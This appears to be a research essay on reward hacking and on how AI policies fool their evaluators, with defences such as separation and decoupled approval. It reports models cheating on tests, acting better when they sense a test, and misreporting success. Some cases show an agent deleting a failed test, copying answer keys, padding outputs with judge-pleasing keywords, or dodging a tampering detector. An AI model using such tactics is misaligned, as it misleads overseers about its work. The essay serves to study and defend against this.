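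Results depend heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, and reward hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older than any of the models above, to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026 cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

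Cheating is hard to count because whoever judges the model's work can be fooled by it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on human inspection or a judge model by planting loopholes and using a program to detect when a model exploits them. The count is reliable for the planted loopholes but can miss others.

The most direct challenge to the low rates is a quick experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, which the LessWrong user peralice (2026) describes in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. In a task built to tempt models, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced this to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

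Some of Fable 5.2's apparently honest runs were not honest either. The model described its solution with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. At first, peralice thought the automatic graders had wrongly marked these runs as cheating.

The drop from 34% to 7% doesn't prove reward-seeking, because a model could take the extra line as a sign that the tester wants it to behave carefully, and comply for that reason. Højmark and colleagues put the grader in conflict with another party because of this same ambiguity. The post is also tentative, as it reports only a couple of days' work and uses one task for the comparison. But whatever its cause, the drop shows that a model's cheating rate can be much lower in an obvious test than elsewhere.

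### What good behavior under grading cannot show

Suppose that one model does what its developers intend and another does whatever it expects the grader to reward. If the grader rewards the intended behavior, and the second model knows this, both behave identically. Let $E$ be a record of good behavior in graded tests. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{seeker} \mid E)}{P(\text{intended} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{seeker})}{P(E \mid \text{intended})} \times \frac{P(\text{seeker})}{P(\text{intended})}$$

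The first ratio on the right is 1 because both models are equally likely to produce the record, so a thousand good runs leave the odds unchanged.

In practice the ratio is somewhat below 1, because models sometimes misjudge whether a grader is present or what it rewards, and a reward-seeker that guesses wrong may visibly cheat. Low rates of cheating are therefore some evidence against reward-seeking, and they rule out models that cheat regardless of who is looking. This evidence gets weaker as models get better at recognizing tests.

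Training has the same limitation, since two policies that give the same answers receive the same rewards, and the updates can't favor the one with better reasons. When developers penalize cheating they have caught, the model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn only that this grader checks for it. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behavior involved, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules.

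Evidence from ordinary use helps answer this question, because models have less reason to expect a grader there. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the integration tests.

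The rate was similar when Claude carried out alignment research for Anthropic. Another copy of the model monitored about 1,600 transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because the model still tended to write out its plans to misbehave in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

A test can separate the two kinds of model only if the grader's preferences conflict with the developer's and the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues ran such tests on o3, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. They didn't test any of the models that lead Gray Swan's ranking, so a cheating rate of 0.8% could come from either kind of model.

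## How do people win undeserved approval from one another, and what limits it?

Job candidates flatter interviewers, and students repeat their tutors' favorite theories. Some get better ratings than their work deserves, yet employers still learn something from interviews, and universities from essays. Something must therefore limit how far flattery gets people, and a policy trained against an evaluator may not face the same limits.

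### Approval as a reward

The brain responds to approval partly as it does to money. Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, scanned 19 people as they gained money and a good reputation. Both rewards activated overlapping areas of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps people learn from rewards. *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward*, a later study of psychosis, also found an overlap. It linked a weaker response to social reward with more severe loss of motivation and pleasure, so approval probably doesn't affect everyone equally.

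An overlap on a scan doesn't prove that the brain treats social and monetary rewards alike, because each point in the image sums the activity of a very large number of neurons. Wake and Izuma (2017) argued in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* that the two rewards share a code as well as a location.

Agreement can have a similar effect. In *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects*, people received tokens for songs and learned which songs two expert reviewers preferred. The lower part of the striatum was more active when both reviewers shared a person's preference than when both preferred the other song. Receiving a token for the preferred song also activated this region. Someone who agrees with you may therefore be giving you a small reward, even if your opinion is a poor one.

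These responses seem to affect behavior outside the scanner. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analyzed about a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. They borrowed a theory of how quickly rats press a lever for food. Posting again soon takes effort, but waiting means forgoing likes. In the simplest version, a wait of length $\tau$ has an effort cost of $C/\tau$ and loses likes at the average rate $\bar R$, so the best wait is the one that minimizes

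$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \bar R\,\tau, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \tau^* = \sqrt{C/\bar R}$$

Someone who starts to receive four times as many likes should wait half as long between posts. Real users adjusted in the predicted direction, and for about 70% of those on Instagram, a model that learned from likes fit the timing of posts better than one that didn't. Lindström and colleagues then ran an experiment with 176 people on an imitation platform, where they varied how often participants received likes and confirmed that this influenced how quickly they posted.

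Habit also affects how people post on social media. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026; not the alignment researcher Turner) fitted seven models to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The models that combined reward learning with habit did best, and the most frequent posters showed more signs of habit.

Both studies measured when people posted but not what they wrote, so they don't show that likes teach people to write what their audience wants to hear. Lindström and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people whose posts received negative evaluations later wrote worse ones, the opposite of what simple reward learning predicts.

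People can't make themselves find criticism as pleasant as praise just by thinking about it, but they can seek out praise by choosing agreeable friends or posting whatever gets likes. Some even arrange for fake likes. Lindström and colleagues added the discussion forums partly because fake likes and commercial motives could distort the Instagram data. Other people can also supply the praise, and they may want something in return.

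### Ingratiation

Research on this behavior largely began with the social psychologist Edward Jones, who published *Ingratiation* in 1964. Tulips (1977), in *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters*, quotes his definition of ingratiation as behavior "designed to increase the attractiveness of the actor to the target". Jones listed three tactics: flattering the target, agreeing with the target's opinions, and presenting oneself as likable or deserving. A student uses the third when he tells a tutor that he wrote his essay under great pressure from other work, so that an ordinary essay looks like an achievement.

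Jones thought that people weigh the possible gain against the risk and against their own discomfort at being insincere. In symbols, someone will ingratiate when

$$q\,y > (1 - q)\,z + m$$

where $q$ is the chance of success, $y$ the benefit, $z$ the cost of the target's disapproval if the attempt fails, and $m$ the moral discomfort. If $y$ is 10, $z$ is 30 and $m$ is 1, flattery is worthwhile only if it works more than about 78% of the time. If $z$ and $m$ are both zero, any chance of success will do.

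Experiments from the 1960s suggest that people respond to the risk of being found out. Stires and Jones had an interviewer assign people to either a well-paid job as an assistant or a badly paid clerical one. Some people believed the interviewer knew that his preference decided the assignment, while others believed he thought a coin toss would decide it. People described themselves more modestly if they thought he knew, presumably because they expected him to be on his guard. Gergen and Wishnov found that people were also more modest when they expected to meet the other person again. Tulips suggests that they avoided boasts which later meetings might expose.

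The threat of detection can make ingratiation subtler without stopping it. Jones and his colleagues told junior naval trainees to ingratiate themselves with someone of higher status, and the trainees played down their own qualities on the points that mattered most to them. Jones read this as an indirect compliment to the superior.

Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, combined the available experiments and found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of performance and a significantly larger one on liking. The effects varied with the tactic, how transparent it was, and whether the person judging was its target or an onlooker.

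Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, give more recent figures from 18 articles covering 8,635 people. They studied *impression management*, a broader category that includes self-promotion. The table shows its correlation with ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Tactic and rating | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
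| Any tactic, interview rated by the interviewer | 0.27 | 0.19 to 0.35 |
| Any tactic, interview rated by an observer | 0.11 | −0.06 to 0.29 |
| Self-promotion, interview | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.35 |
| Self-promotion, job performance | 0.18 | −0.04 to 0.39 |
| Ingratiation and similar, interview | 0.17 | 0.08 to 0.26 |
| Ingratiation and similar, job performance | 0.25 | 0.23 to 0.28 |

Even the largest of these correlations, 0.27, accounts for only about 7% of the variation in ratings. Some of that 7% may be deserved, since the definition includes honest efforts to show one's strengths, and many jobs require tact.

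Ratings by an observer look less vulnerable. Peck and Levashina think an interviewer who has to ask questions, respond and judge at once has trouble separating charm from substance. They suggest having one person ask the questions and another give the rating. But the two intervals overlap a good deal, and the observer's figure comes from only eight results, so the advantage is uncertain.

Familiarity doesn't seem to protect people from ingratiation either. A supervisor who has watched someone work for a year can check their boasts, which may be why self-promotion had no clear effect on job ratings. Compliments are harder to check, and tactics aimed at pleasing others were related at least as strongly to job ratings as to interview ratings. The estimate for job ratings is less certain than its narrow interval suggests, because a single study supplied about 90% of its participants. An earlier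 analysis by Higgins, Judge and Ferris, which Peck and Levashina cite, found a correlation of 0.33 for ingratiation in laboratory studies and 0.21 in field studies.

### Why targets believe what onlookers doubt

If you watch a colleague praise the boss's judgment just before asking for a favor, you will probably suspect a motive, but the boss may not. Roos Vonk argued in 2002 that people want to believe good things about themselves, so they give their flatterers more credit than an onlooker would. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, review several other reasons why flattery works. Most people already have a fairly good opinion of themselves, so praise sounds accurate and they don't examine it. They also feel they owe something in return for a compliment, and are uncomfortable refusing a request.

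So a boss can reward a flatterer without believing the flattery. But across 13 studies with 4,612 participants, Rogers and colleagues found that people who saw a leader do favors for a flatterer often thought the leader had naively fallen for it. They judged the leader less competent, felt less committed to them, and thought the organization less fair. Newcomers, however, sometimes found an unfamiliar leader warmer for granting the favor.

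This gives leaders a reason to resist flattery, as long as others are watching and the leaders care what they think. But onlookers aren't neutral judges. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied people who saw someone else receive a compliment that seemed sincere. On reflection, these onlookers could think well of the flatterer, but they also spontaneously compared themselves with the person being praised. An onlooker's irritation may therefore come more from envy than from insight into the flatterer.

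Knowing that praise is insincere does not make a person immune to it. In the 2010 study *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta showed 55 students a leaflet from a fictional department store that blatantly flattered its readers. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where they did the work, they measured the students' instant and more considered reactions to the store, then asked about it again three days later. The students could consciously discount the flattery, but their instant reaction stayed favorable. According to the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, that instant reaction had more influence on what followed than the considered one.

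Medical Economics reports that the effect was stronger in students who had first criticized themselves and weaker in those who had affirmed their own worth. This supports Vonk's view that flattery works because people want to think well of themselves. The result gives some reason to trust a reasoned rating over a quick thumbs-up, and to doubt that warning raters about flattery will be enough, though judging an imaginary shop is very different from deciding whether to promote a colleague.

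### A signal the receiver can't ignore

In two essays, published in 1978 and 1984, John Krebs and Richard Dawkins argued that animal signals, which biologists had mainly described as a way of sharing information, are often better understood as manipulation. Natural selection favors a call or display if it gets other animals to do something that benefits the signaler. It also favors receivers that aren't fooled, so the two sides can end up in an arms race. Receivers will keep responding as long as it benefits them on average, so signalers can still exploit them in many individual cases.

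The female common cuckoo, for example, lays her egg in another bird's nest, often a reed warbler's, and the chick pushes the other eggs out soon after it hatches. It then needs about as much food as a whole brood of reed warblers. In the 1990s, Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble showed that it gets this much by begging so rapidly that it sounds like a nestful of chicks. When the researchers put a blackbird chick of similar size in the nest, the reed warblers brought it less food. When the researchers also played cuckoo calls through a loudspeaker, the reed warblers fed the blackbird chick as much as they would a cuckoo.

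A reed warbler that ignored begging calls could not be fooled by a cuckoo chick's calls, but it also would not know how much food its own chicks needed. An evaluator has a similar problem because it has to read the output that could be used to manipulate it.

Arnon Lotem pointed out in 1993 that learning to tell cuckoo chicks from their own could leave birds worse off. Suppose a bird learns what its young look like from the first brood it raises, and afterwards rejects any chick that looks different. If the first brood is its own, the bird is safe from cuckoos for life, but if the first chick is a cuckoo, the bird will reject its own young every year from then on. A bird that accepts every chick loses only the broods that cuckoos take over, so accepting every chick can be the better rule. An evaluator that learns its standard from examples runs the same risk, because a few corrupted examples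 can do lasting damage if they come early or count heavily.

### When do signals stay honest?

Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a signal can be reliable because it is costly, like a peacock's tail, which a weak bird could not afford to carry. Biologists doubted this for years, until Alan Grafen showed in 1990 that it could work mathematically. The cost alone isn't enough, however. Suppose a signal brings a benefit $B$ to any animal that sends it, and costs $c_{\text{strong}}$ for a strong animal and $c_{\text{weak}}$ for a weak one. Only strong animals gain by signaling if

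$$c_{\text{strong}} < B < c_{\text{weak}}$$

A signal between animals can stay honest because an animal loses more by faking it than by sending it truthfully. Suppose an animal gains 10 by sending the signal, but loses 4 if the signal is true and 15 if it is fake. Only truthful animals benefit from sending it, so the signal is honest. If both kinds of animal lose 4, they all send it and it reveals nothing. If both lose 12, none of them send it.

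Signallers can also differ in how much they gain from a signal, rather than in how hard it is to send. A starving chick gains more from another mouthful than a well-fed one does, so if begging takes some effort, only the hungry chick has reason to beg hard. An ordinary chick has a further reason not to exaggerate, because the extra food would otherwise go to brothers and sisters that share its genes. The cuckoo chick has no relatives in the nest, so it lacks that reason.

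A signal that is easy to produce can still stay honest if other animals test it often enough and punish bluffers. Some paper wasps have black facial markings that indicate fighting ability, and the pigment is probably easy to produce. Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale painted wasps' faces to exaggerate or otherwise change the markings, and reported in 2004 that rivals were more aggressive toward these wasps.

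Much of what students submit works like Zahavi's signals. Three pages of clear working are hard to produce without understanding the problem, so a marker can reasonably take them as evidence of understanding. A language model can produce fluent working about as easily when it is wrong as when it is right, so the neat layout of the pictures answer was almost no evidence that the answer was correct.

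### Managers who do better by not listening

Even a manager who can't be fooled may have reason to stop people from making their case, because they could spend that time working. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts made this argument in their 1988 paper *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*. Managers need information from their subordinates, who also care about what the managers decide. Subordinates therefore spend time on *influence activities*, such as lobbying, polishing their credentials and presenting the facts selectively.

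Suppose a manager has to fill one attractive post. If she hears every candidate's case instead of promoting whoever has been there longest, she makes a better choice, worth 50 hours of work to the firm, but each candidate spends 10 hours lobbying. Overall, the firm gains 20 hours with three candidates (50 − 30) but loses 50 with ten (50 − 100), even if the manager sees through every exaggeration and picks the best person. No candidate can safely stop lobbying alone, because the manager expects everyone to lobby and would take a modest application as a sign of a weak candidate.

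Milgrom and Roberts suggest that an organization may therefore do best to restrict access to the decision-maker, or to bind the decision-maker to a rule such as seniority. The organization can also make the decision matter less to those involved, for instance by narrowing the pay gap between the two jobs. Each remedy has a drawback. Promotion by seniority, for example, gives nobody a reason to lobby, but it sometimes promotes the wrong person.

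Anonymous marking is a cheaper remedy of the same kind. A student may have charmed the marker in seminars all year, but none of that helps once the name is off the script. The marker loses very little, because the name says almost nothing about the quality of the essay. The essay itself is another matter. A student who can guess who will mark it can still cite the marker's books and defend the marker's opinions, and no one can remove that influence by hiding the essay from the person who has to mark it. (Restricting what a judge model reads runs into the same difficulty.)

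### How a trained policy differs from a flatterer

People get far fewer attempts at winning approval than a policy does. Lyu and colleagues' policies each made tens of thousands in a short run. People do seem to improve with practice. Peck and Levashina found a correlation of 0.36 between impression management and interview ratings for people already in work, but only 0.15 for students, and they suggest that impression management may be a learned skill. But people learn it over years, from a handful of interviews.

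People also remember past attempts to win their approval. Suppose a boss has a 5% chance of noticing each piece of insincere praise. A flatterer's chance of getting through 100 attempts unnoticed is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, and once the boss notices one, she may start to doubt all the earlier compliments as well. A frozen judge has no memory of earlier answers, so however many times it has rejected a trick, the policy's next attempt has the same chance of success.

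Training removes most of the $z$ in Jones's inequality. It sometimes removes all of it on a problem that the policy can't solve, because a failed trick scores no worse than the failed honest attempts in its group. A human flatterer's $z$ is almost never reduced this much. A policy also doesn't have anything like $m$, unless its earlier training has made it reluctant to deceive.

An evaluator that learns can become harder or easier to fool. A boss can become wary of a particular employee, and a developer can likewise correct a preference model's errors by refitting it. But a boss may also grow fond of a flatterer, and a preference model can learn a bias from the very answers it is supposed to judge, as in Hahm and colleagues' experiment. This is another instance of Lotem's problem, which a frozen judge avoids by giving up the chance to improve. The reed warbler is in between, since an individual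 bird may not learn to reject a cuckoo chick, but its species can evolve defenses over many generations, and cuckoos have to evolve in response.

Someone who approves bad work often suffers for it. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo loses its whole brood, a manager who hires badly has to work with the result, and leaders who reward flatterers lose respect. Peck and Levashina expected impression management to work less well in real interviews than in laboratory ones because real interviewers have to answer for the people they hire. Their averages fit this, at 0.18 for real interviews and 0.24 for laboratory ones, although the difference is small and went the other way for ingratiation and similar tactics. A judge model loses nothing when it accepts a wrong answer. Users are harmed instead, and so is the developer if anyone finds out. Paid raters are more like the judge model than the manager,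 unless they earn more for being right, as in Wen and colleagues' study.

The policy and the flatterer differ most in intent. Jones defines ingratiation as behavior *designed* to please, so it requires intent. A cuckoo chick doesn't need to know that reed warblers exist, because selection favored calls that happened to bring its ancestors more food. Wang's policy, which had no information about its judge, resembles the cuckoo more than the flatterer. The late version of o3 that broke its promise after reasoning about what the grader would check is closer to Jones's flatterer, because its behavior depended on what it inferred the evaluator wanted. Making detection more likely can discourage someone who weighs risks, or push them toward subtler tactics. With a policy like Wang's, it helps only if the developer lowers the reward for the failures it detects.

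The analogy also fails in other ways. Flattery works on people because they enjoy it, but there is no good reason to think that enjoyment explains why a judge model accepts a lone "{" as an answer. No person would accept that answer, so experience with human flatterers doesn't help a developer predict that a model will. Remedies that work on human vanity, such as having raters affirm their own worth before they start, might help human raters but have no obvious counterpart for a model. The two cases are more alike when a language model tries to please a user, because the user then has to resist the same pleasant agreement that Jones studied, usually with no onlooker to express doubt.

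Approval between people is also often worth having for its own sake. An untrue compliment on a friend's bad haircut does little harm if the friend wanted kindness rather than an accurate assessment, but the same compliment could do more harm in a preference model's training data.

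## Can separation protect an evaluator that must read the output?

*Separation* means any design that lets a policy influence its evaluator only through the output to be scored, just as anonymous marking lets a student influence the marker only through the essay. It can stop a policy from editing its own score, but a persuasive answer still reaches the evaluator unless the developer also limits how much of the answer the evaluator reads.

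### What separation closes

Separation blocks side access to the judge's weights, the scoring code, stored scores and the answer key, but answer keys are easily left where a model can read them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that reviewed commercial contracts while an automatic optimizer rewrote their prompts to raise their scores. In early runs, the agents could open files, including saved results from previous evaluations that contained the expected answers. They copied the answers word for word and passed all 47 cases. In a sealed environment with no tools or old files, the same system passed 68.1% of cases. The perfect score revealed the cheating because one case wrongly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a violation, which no honest reviewer would have done.

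Coding agents need tools, so a developer can't remove them all. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead describes having the model work on a software problem in one environment and submit a patch (a set of changes to the code). A separate environment then tests the patch, so the model can't directly carry over anything else it altered. The developers also deleted the part of each project's history that came after the problem arose, since it could reveal the real fix.

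The patch itself still has to reach the tests, and it may exploit a gap in them. The developers therefore added a judge model that read the patches that had passed and gave zero reward to any it considered a successful hack. The judge can only take reward away, so a patch that fools it keeps what the tests awarded but gains nothing more.

In Wahi's system, the optimizer also found a trick that didn't require access to any files. A judge compared the agent's explanations with a human reviewer's and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimizer had the agent begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faults in contracts. (These results are from single runs, and the test sets for explanations had at most 19 cases each.) Sealing off the answer key would not have prevented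 the trick, because the keywords were in the output.

### Why it cannot close everything

The general argument has three premises: the reward has to depend on the output, the evaluator sometimes misreads the output, and training favors whatever the evaluator overrates. To see how they fit together, write the observed reward for an answer $y$ as $r(y) = r^*(y) + e(y)$, where $r^*$ is the intended reward and $e$ is the evaluator's error. Leaving aside clipping and the division by the standard deviation, the average update is

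$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[e(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first term trains the policy on the task. The second term is zero if the error is the same for every answer. Otherwise, it generally pushes the policy toward answers that the evaluator overrates. Separation doesn't change $e(y)$, because it still lets $y$ through to the evaluator.

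*Checking the Checkers* describes an apparent exception to the first premise. Training on random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The Qwen model may have seen the test problems before, or clipping may have strengthened useful habits it already had. In either case, the random rewards contained no information about which answers were right. To teach a policy something it can't already do, a developer needs a reward that depends on the output.

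Evaluators differ greatly in how they err. The same survey reports a comparison in which a rule-based answer checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. So the second premise is weak for short mathematical answers and much stronger for tasks that need a reader.

A theorem seems to imply that any remaining error can be exploited. A substitute reward is *hackable* if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, over a sufficiently large set of policies, a substitute is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards assigns every policy the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result, along with a more hopeful one for finite sets of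 policies. A language model's probabilities can vary almost continuously, so the discouraging result is more relevant.

But "hackable" is a very broad label, because the theorem proves only that a harmful change in policy exists, not that training will make it. Suppose three answers are truly worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and a judge scores them 1, 0.4 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a true reward of 0.5 and an observed reward of 0.4. A policy that gives the best answer 45% of the time and the worst answer otherwise has 0.45 on both. Switching from the first to the second raises the observed reward and lowers the true one, so the judge is hackable. Training on its scores should still end with the best answer, because the judge ranks that answer first.

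*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion, that reward hacking is a "structural inevitability". Its argument comes from economics. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that people with several duties shift effort toward the ones that are easy to measure, and a reward model also measures fewer things than its designers care about. The conclusion may be true of a policy that optimizes perfectly, but actual training stops well short of that. For example, no policy exploited the most accurate of the first four judges that Lyu and colleagues tested.

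The third premise also needs a qualification, since some errors only slow training down. If an evaluator's errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is right, their effect comes down mainly to one number:

$$J = \text{share of right answers accepted} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}$$

According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), errors of this kind mostly delay learning when $J$ is positive, but extra training doesn't help when $J$ is zero or negative. The language model above accepted 83.8% of right answers and 33.6% of wrong ones, so its $J$ is about 0.5. If its errors were random, a policy would learn from it at roughly half speed.

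Errors that depend on the wording are more dangerous, but even they don't always spread. Egashira and colleagues rewarded particular three-word phrases regardless of whether the answer was correct. Phrases that were rare at first and tended to occur in wrong answers became rarer still, since the policy earned more reward by getting sums right. In another experiment, the checker rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo model kept using English but added repetitive words that caused errors in the language-detection program. Both models still learned the arithmetic, so a policy can adapt to an evaluator's mistake without being ruined by it.

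Separation therefore leaves a narrower problem than "any error", namely overrated text that the policy actually produces and that beats its honest attempts.

### Scoring an action that the policy did not take

Everitt and Hutter don't expect separation methods such as isolating or encrypting the reward process to scale indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses. They would prefer an agent that has no incentive to get around them.

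In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) showed how to remove that reason for one class of tampering. They start with a simple scheme in which the agent describes each action to a supervisor, who scores it before the agent carries it out. An action that corrupts the scores can't corrupt its own, because the supervisor has already given it. But the scheme is impractical, since the agent would have to wait for a person at every step.

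*Decoupled approval* avoids the wait by drawing two actions at each step:

1. In state $s$, the policy draws an action $a$ to carry out. It independently draws a second action $k$, called the query, using the same probabilities.
2. The agent carries out $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$ and may corrupt the feedback.
3. The supervisor scores the query at $\delta(s, k)$, according to how good it would be to take that action in state $s$, including its later consequences. The agent receives $\delta(s, k) + c_{s'}$, where $c_{s'}$ is the corruption.
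4. The update makes the query, not the action carried out, more or less likely.

The proof that this works takes two lines. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The corruption depends on $a$, which the policy drew independently of $k$, so its average separates out as a factor. The factor beside it is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1:

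$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \sum_k \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

So on average, the agent learns as though nobody had touched the feedback. In ordinary training, $a$ and $k$ are the same action, so the corruption can't be separated out, and the agent learns to cause it.

The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to the score for every query. GRPO already removes errors that are equal across a group of answers. If a judge scored every answer in a group 0.05 too high, the mean would rise by 0.05 and each answer's credit would stay the same.

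Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can push or throw them. These are the results for their main task:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
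| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval. The agent maximizes approval one step at a time, so it had no reason to look for the blocks, but it threw any it came across while gathering apples. Decoupling lowered the tampering rate to that of an agent that could gain nothing by moving the blocks, so the remaining cases were probably accidents. Versions that used Q-learning, a different learning method, tampered in 26% of episodes with plain approval and 12% with decoupled approval.

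In its initial test, the detector caught all the tampering by an agent it hadn't trained on. But the agent that trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These figures average only two runs per agent. The supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so its approval was far more reliable than a person's would be. Decoupling may also make a person's job harder, since they have to imagine the results of an action that the agent didn't take.

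### Answers that raise their own scores

Uesato and colleagues say their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves. In their game, a supervisor can consider whether throwing a block is a good idea without anyone throwing it. But a judge can't score a persuasive answer without reading it, and reading it corrupts the score.

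Suppose a policy can give an honest answer worth 1 or a persuasive answer worth 0, and is equally likely to give either. The persuasive answer causes a corruption of 2. The outcome depends on which scores that corruption affects:

| Training method and corruption | Average score, honest | Average score, persuasive | Update favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, persuasive answer raises its own score | 1 | 2 | Persuasion by 1 |
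| Decoupled, giving the persuasive answer raises the score of any query | 2 | 1 | Honesty by 1 |
| Decoupled, reading the persuasive answer raises its own score | 1 | 2 | Persuasion by 1 |

In the middle row, the policy gives the persuasive answer half the time, so both queries gain an average of 1 and the honest answer keeps its lead. In the last row, only the query about the persuasive answer gains, and decoupling makes no difference. If $p$ is the probability of the honest answer, the average change in its log-odds is proportional to

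$$p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{honest}} - \bar r_{\text{persuasive}})$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score in the table, so the updates in the last two rows have the same size but opposite signs.

Persuasion scores higher in the last row because its corruption of 2 exceeds the real difference in value, which is 1. With a corruption of 0.5, the honest answer would have scored higher by 0.5. By this measure, the pictures answer from Wang's run had a corruption of 0.82, and a correct answer that scored 0.9 would still have outscored it. But the policy can't produce a correct answer to a problem it can't solve.

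Decoupling could still help with the lingering effects of an answer. Suppose a compliment leaves a rater in a generous mood, and she adds half a point to everything she reads for the rest of the day. If she scores answers drawn separately from the one that contained the compliment, they all get the same extra half point, which cancels out. But if the compliment has made her fonder of compliments, only flattering answers get extra points, and the bias remains.

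Uesato and colleagues suggest that their guarantee might still hold if the policy has a low enough chance of choosing a self-aggrandizing action at each step, but they leave this to future work. Starting out rare is not much protection by itself. The strings that Lyu and colleagues planted were rare at first and still spread.

### Showing the evaluator less

Since reading the output is what exposes the evaluator to persuasion, a developer can also limit what it reads. There are four common ways to do this:

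| What the evaluator receives | What can still earn undeserved reward | What the evaluator loses | Where this is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | Lucky guesses and plausible wrong answers | The working, and any basis for partial credit | Questions with a short answer |
| The output without self-praise | False content in neutral language | Tone and style | Technical and factual writing |
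| The output and a reference answer | Text that confuses the comparison, and matches to a wrong reference | Good answers that the reference doesn't cover | Problems that someone has already solved |
| The results of tests or a proof check | Faults that the tests or the formal statement miss | Whatever nobody thought to specify | Code and formal mathematics |

Showing the judge only the final answer greatly reduces what a policy can communicate. In the pictures problem, the judge would have seen "31" without the tidy working above it. If every answer must be a whole number from 0 to 999, a developer could try all thousand possible answers on the judge before training. An answer of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{940}$ possible versions, which is too many to test.

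Hiding the working does deprive the judge of evidence. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) notes that the working is a useful guide when its quality matches that of the answer. But developers often train models only on whether the final answer is right, so a correct answer may follow flawed reasoning. Checking every step can also be harder than checking the answer. Hiding the working therefore loses little useful evidence if the judge can solve the problem itself. If it can't, the working may be its only evidence, but the judge will also have trouble telling whether the working is sound.

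A misleading account of the work can greatly distort an evaluator's judgment. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), researchers rewrote the reasoning of AI agents before judge models assessed whether the agents had succeeded. Inventing progress the agents hadn't made raised the false-positive rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for two judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Judges that were better at interpreting images were harder to mislead, apparently because they relied more on visual evidence of what had happened.

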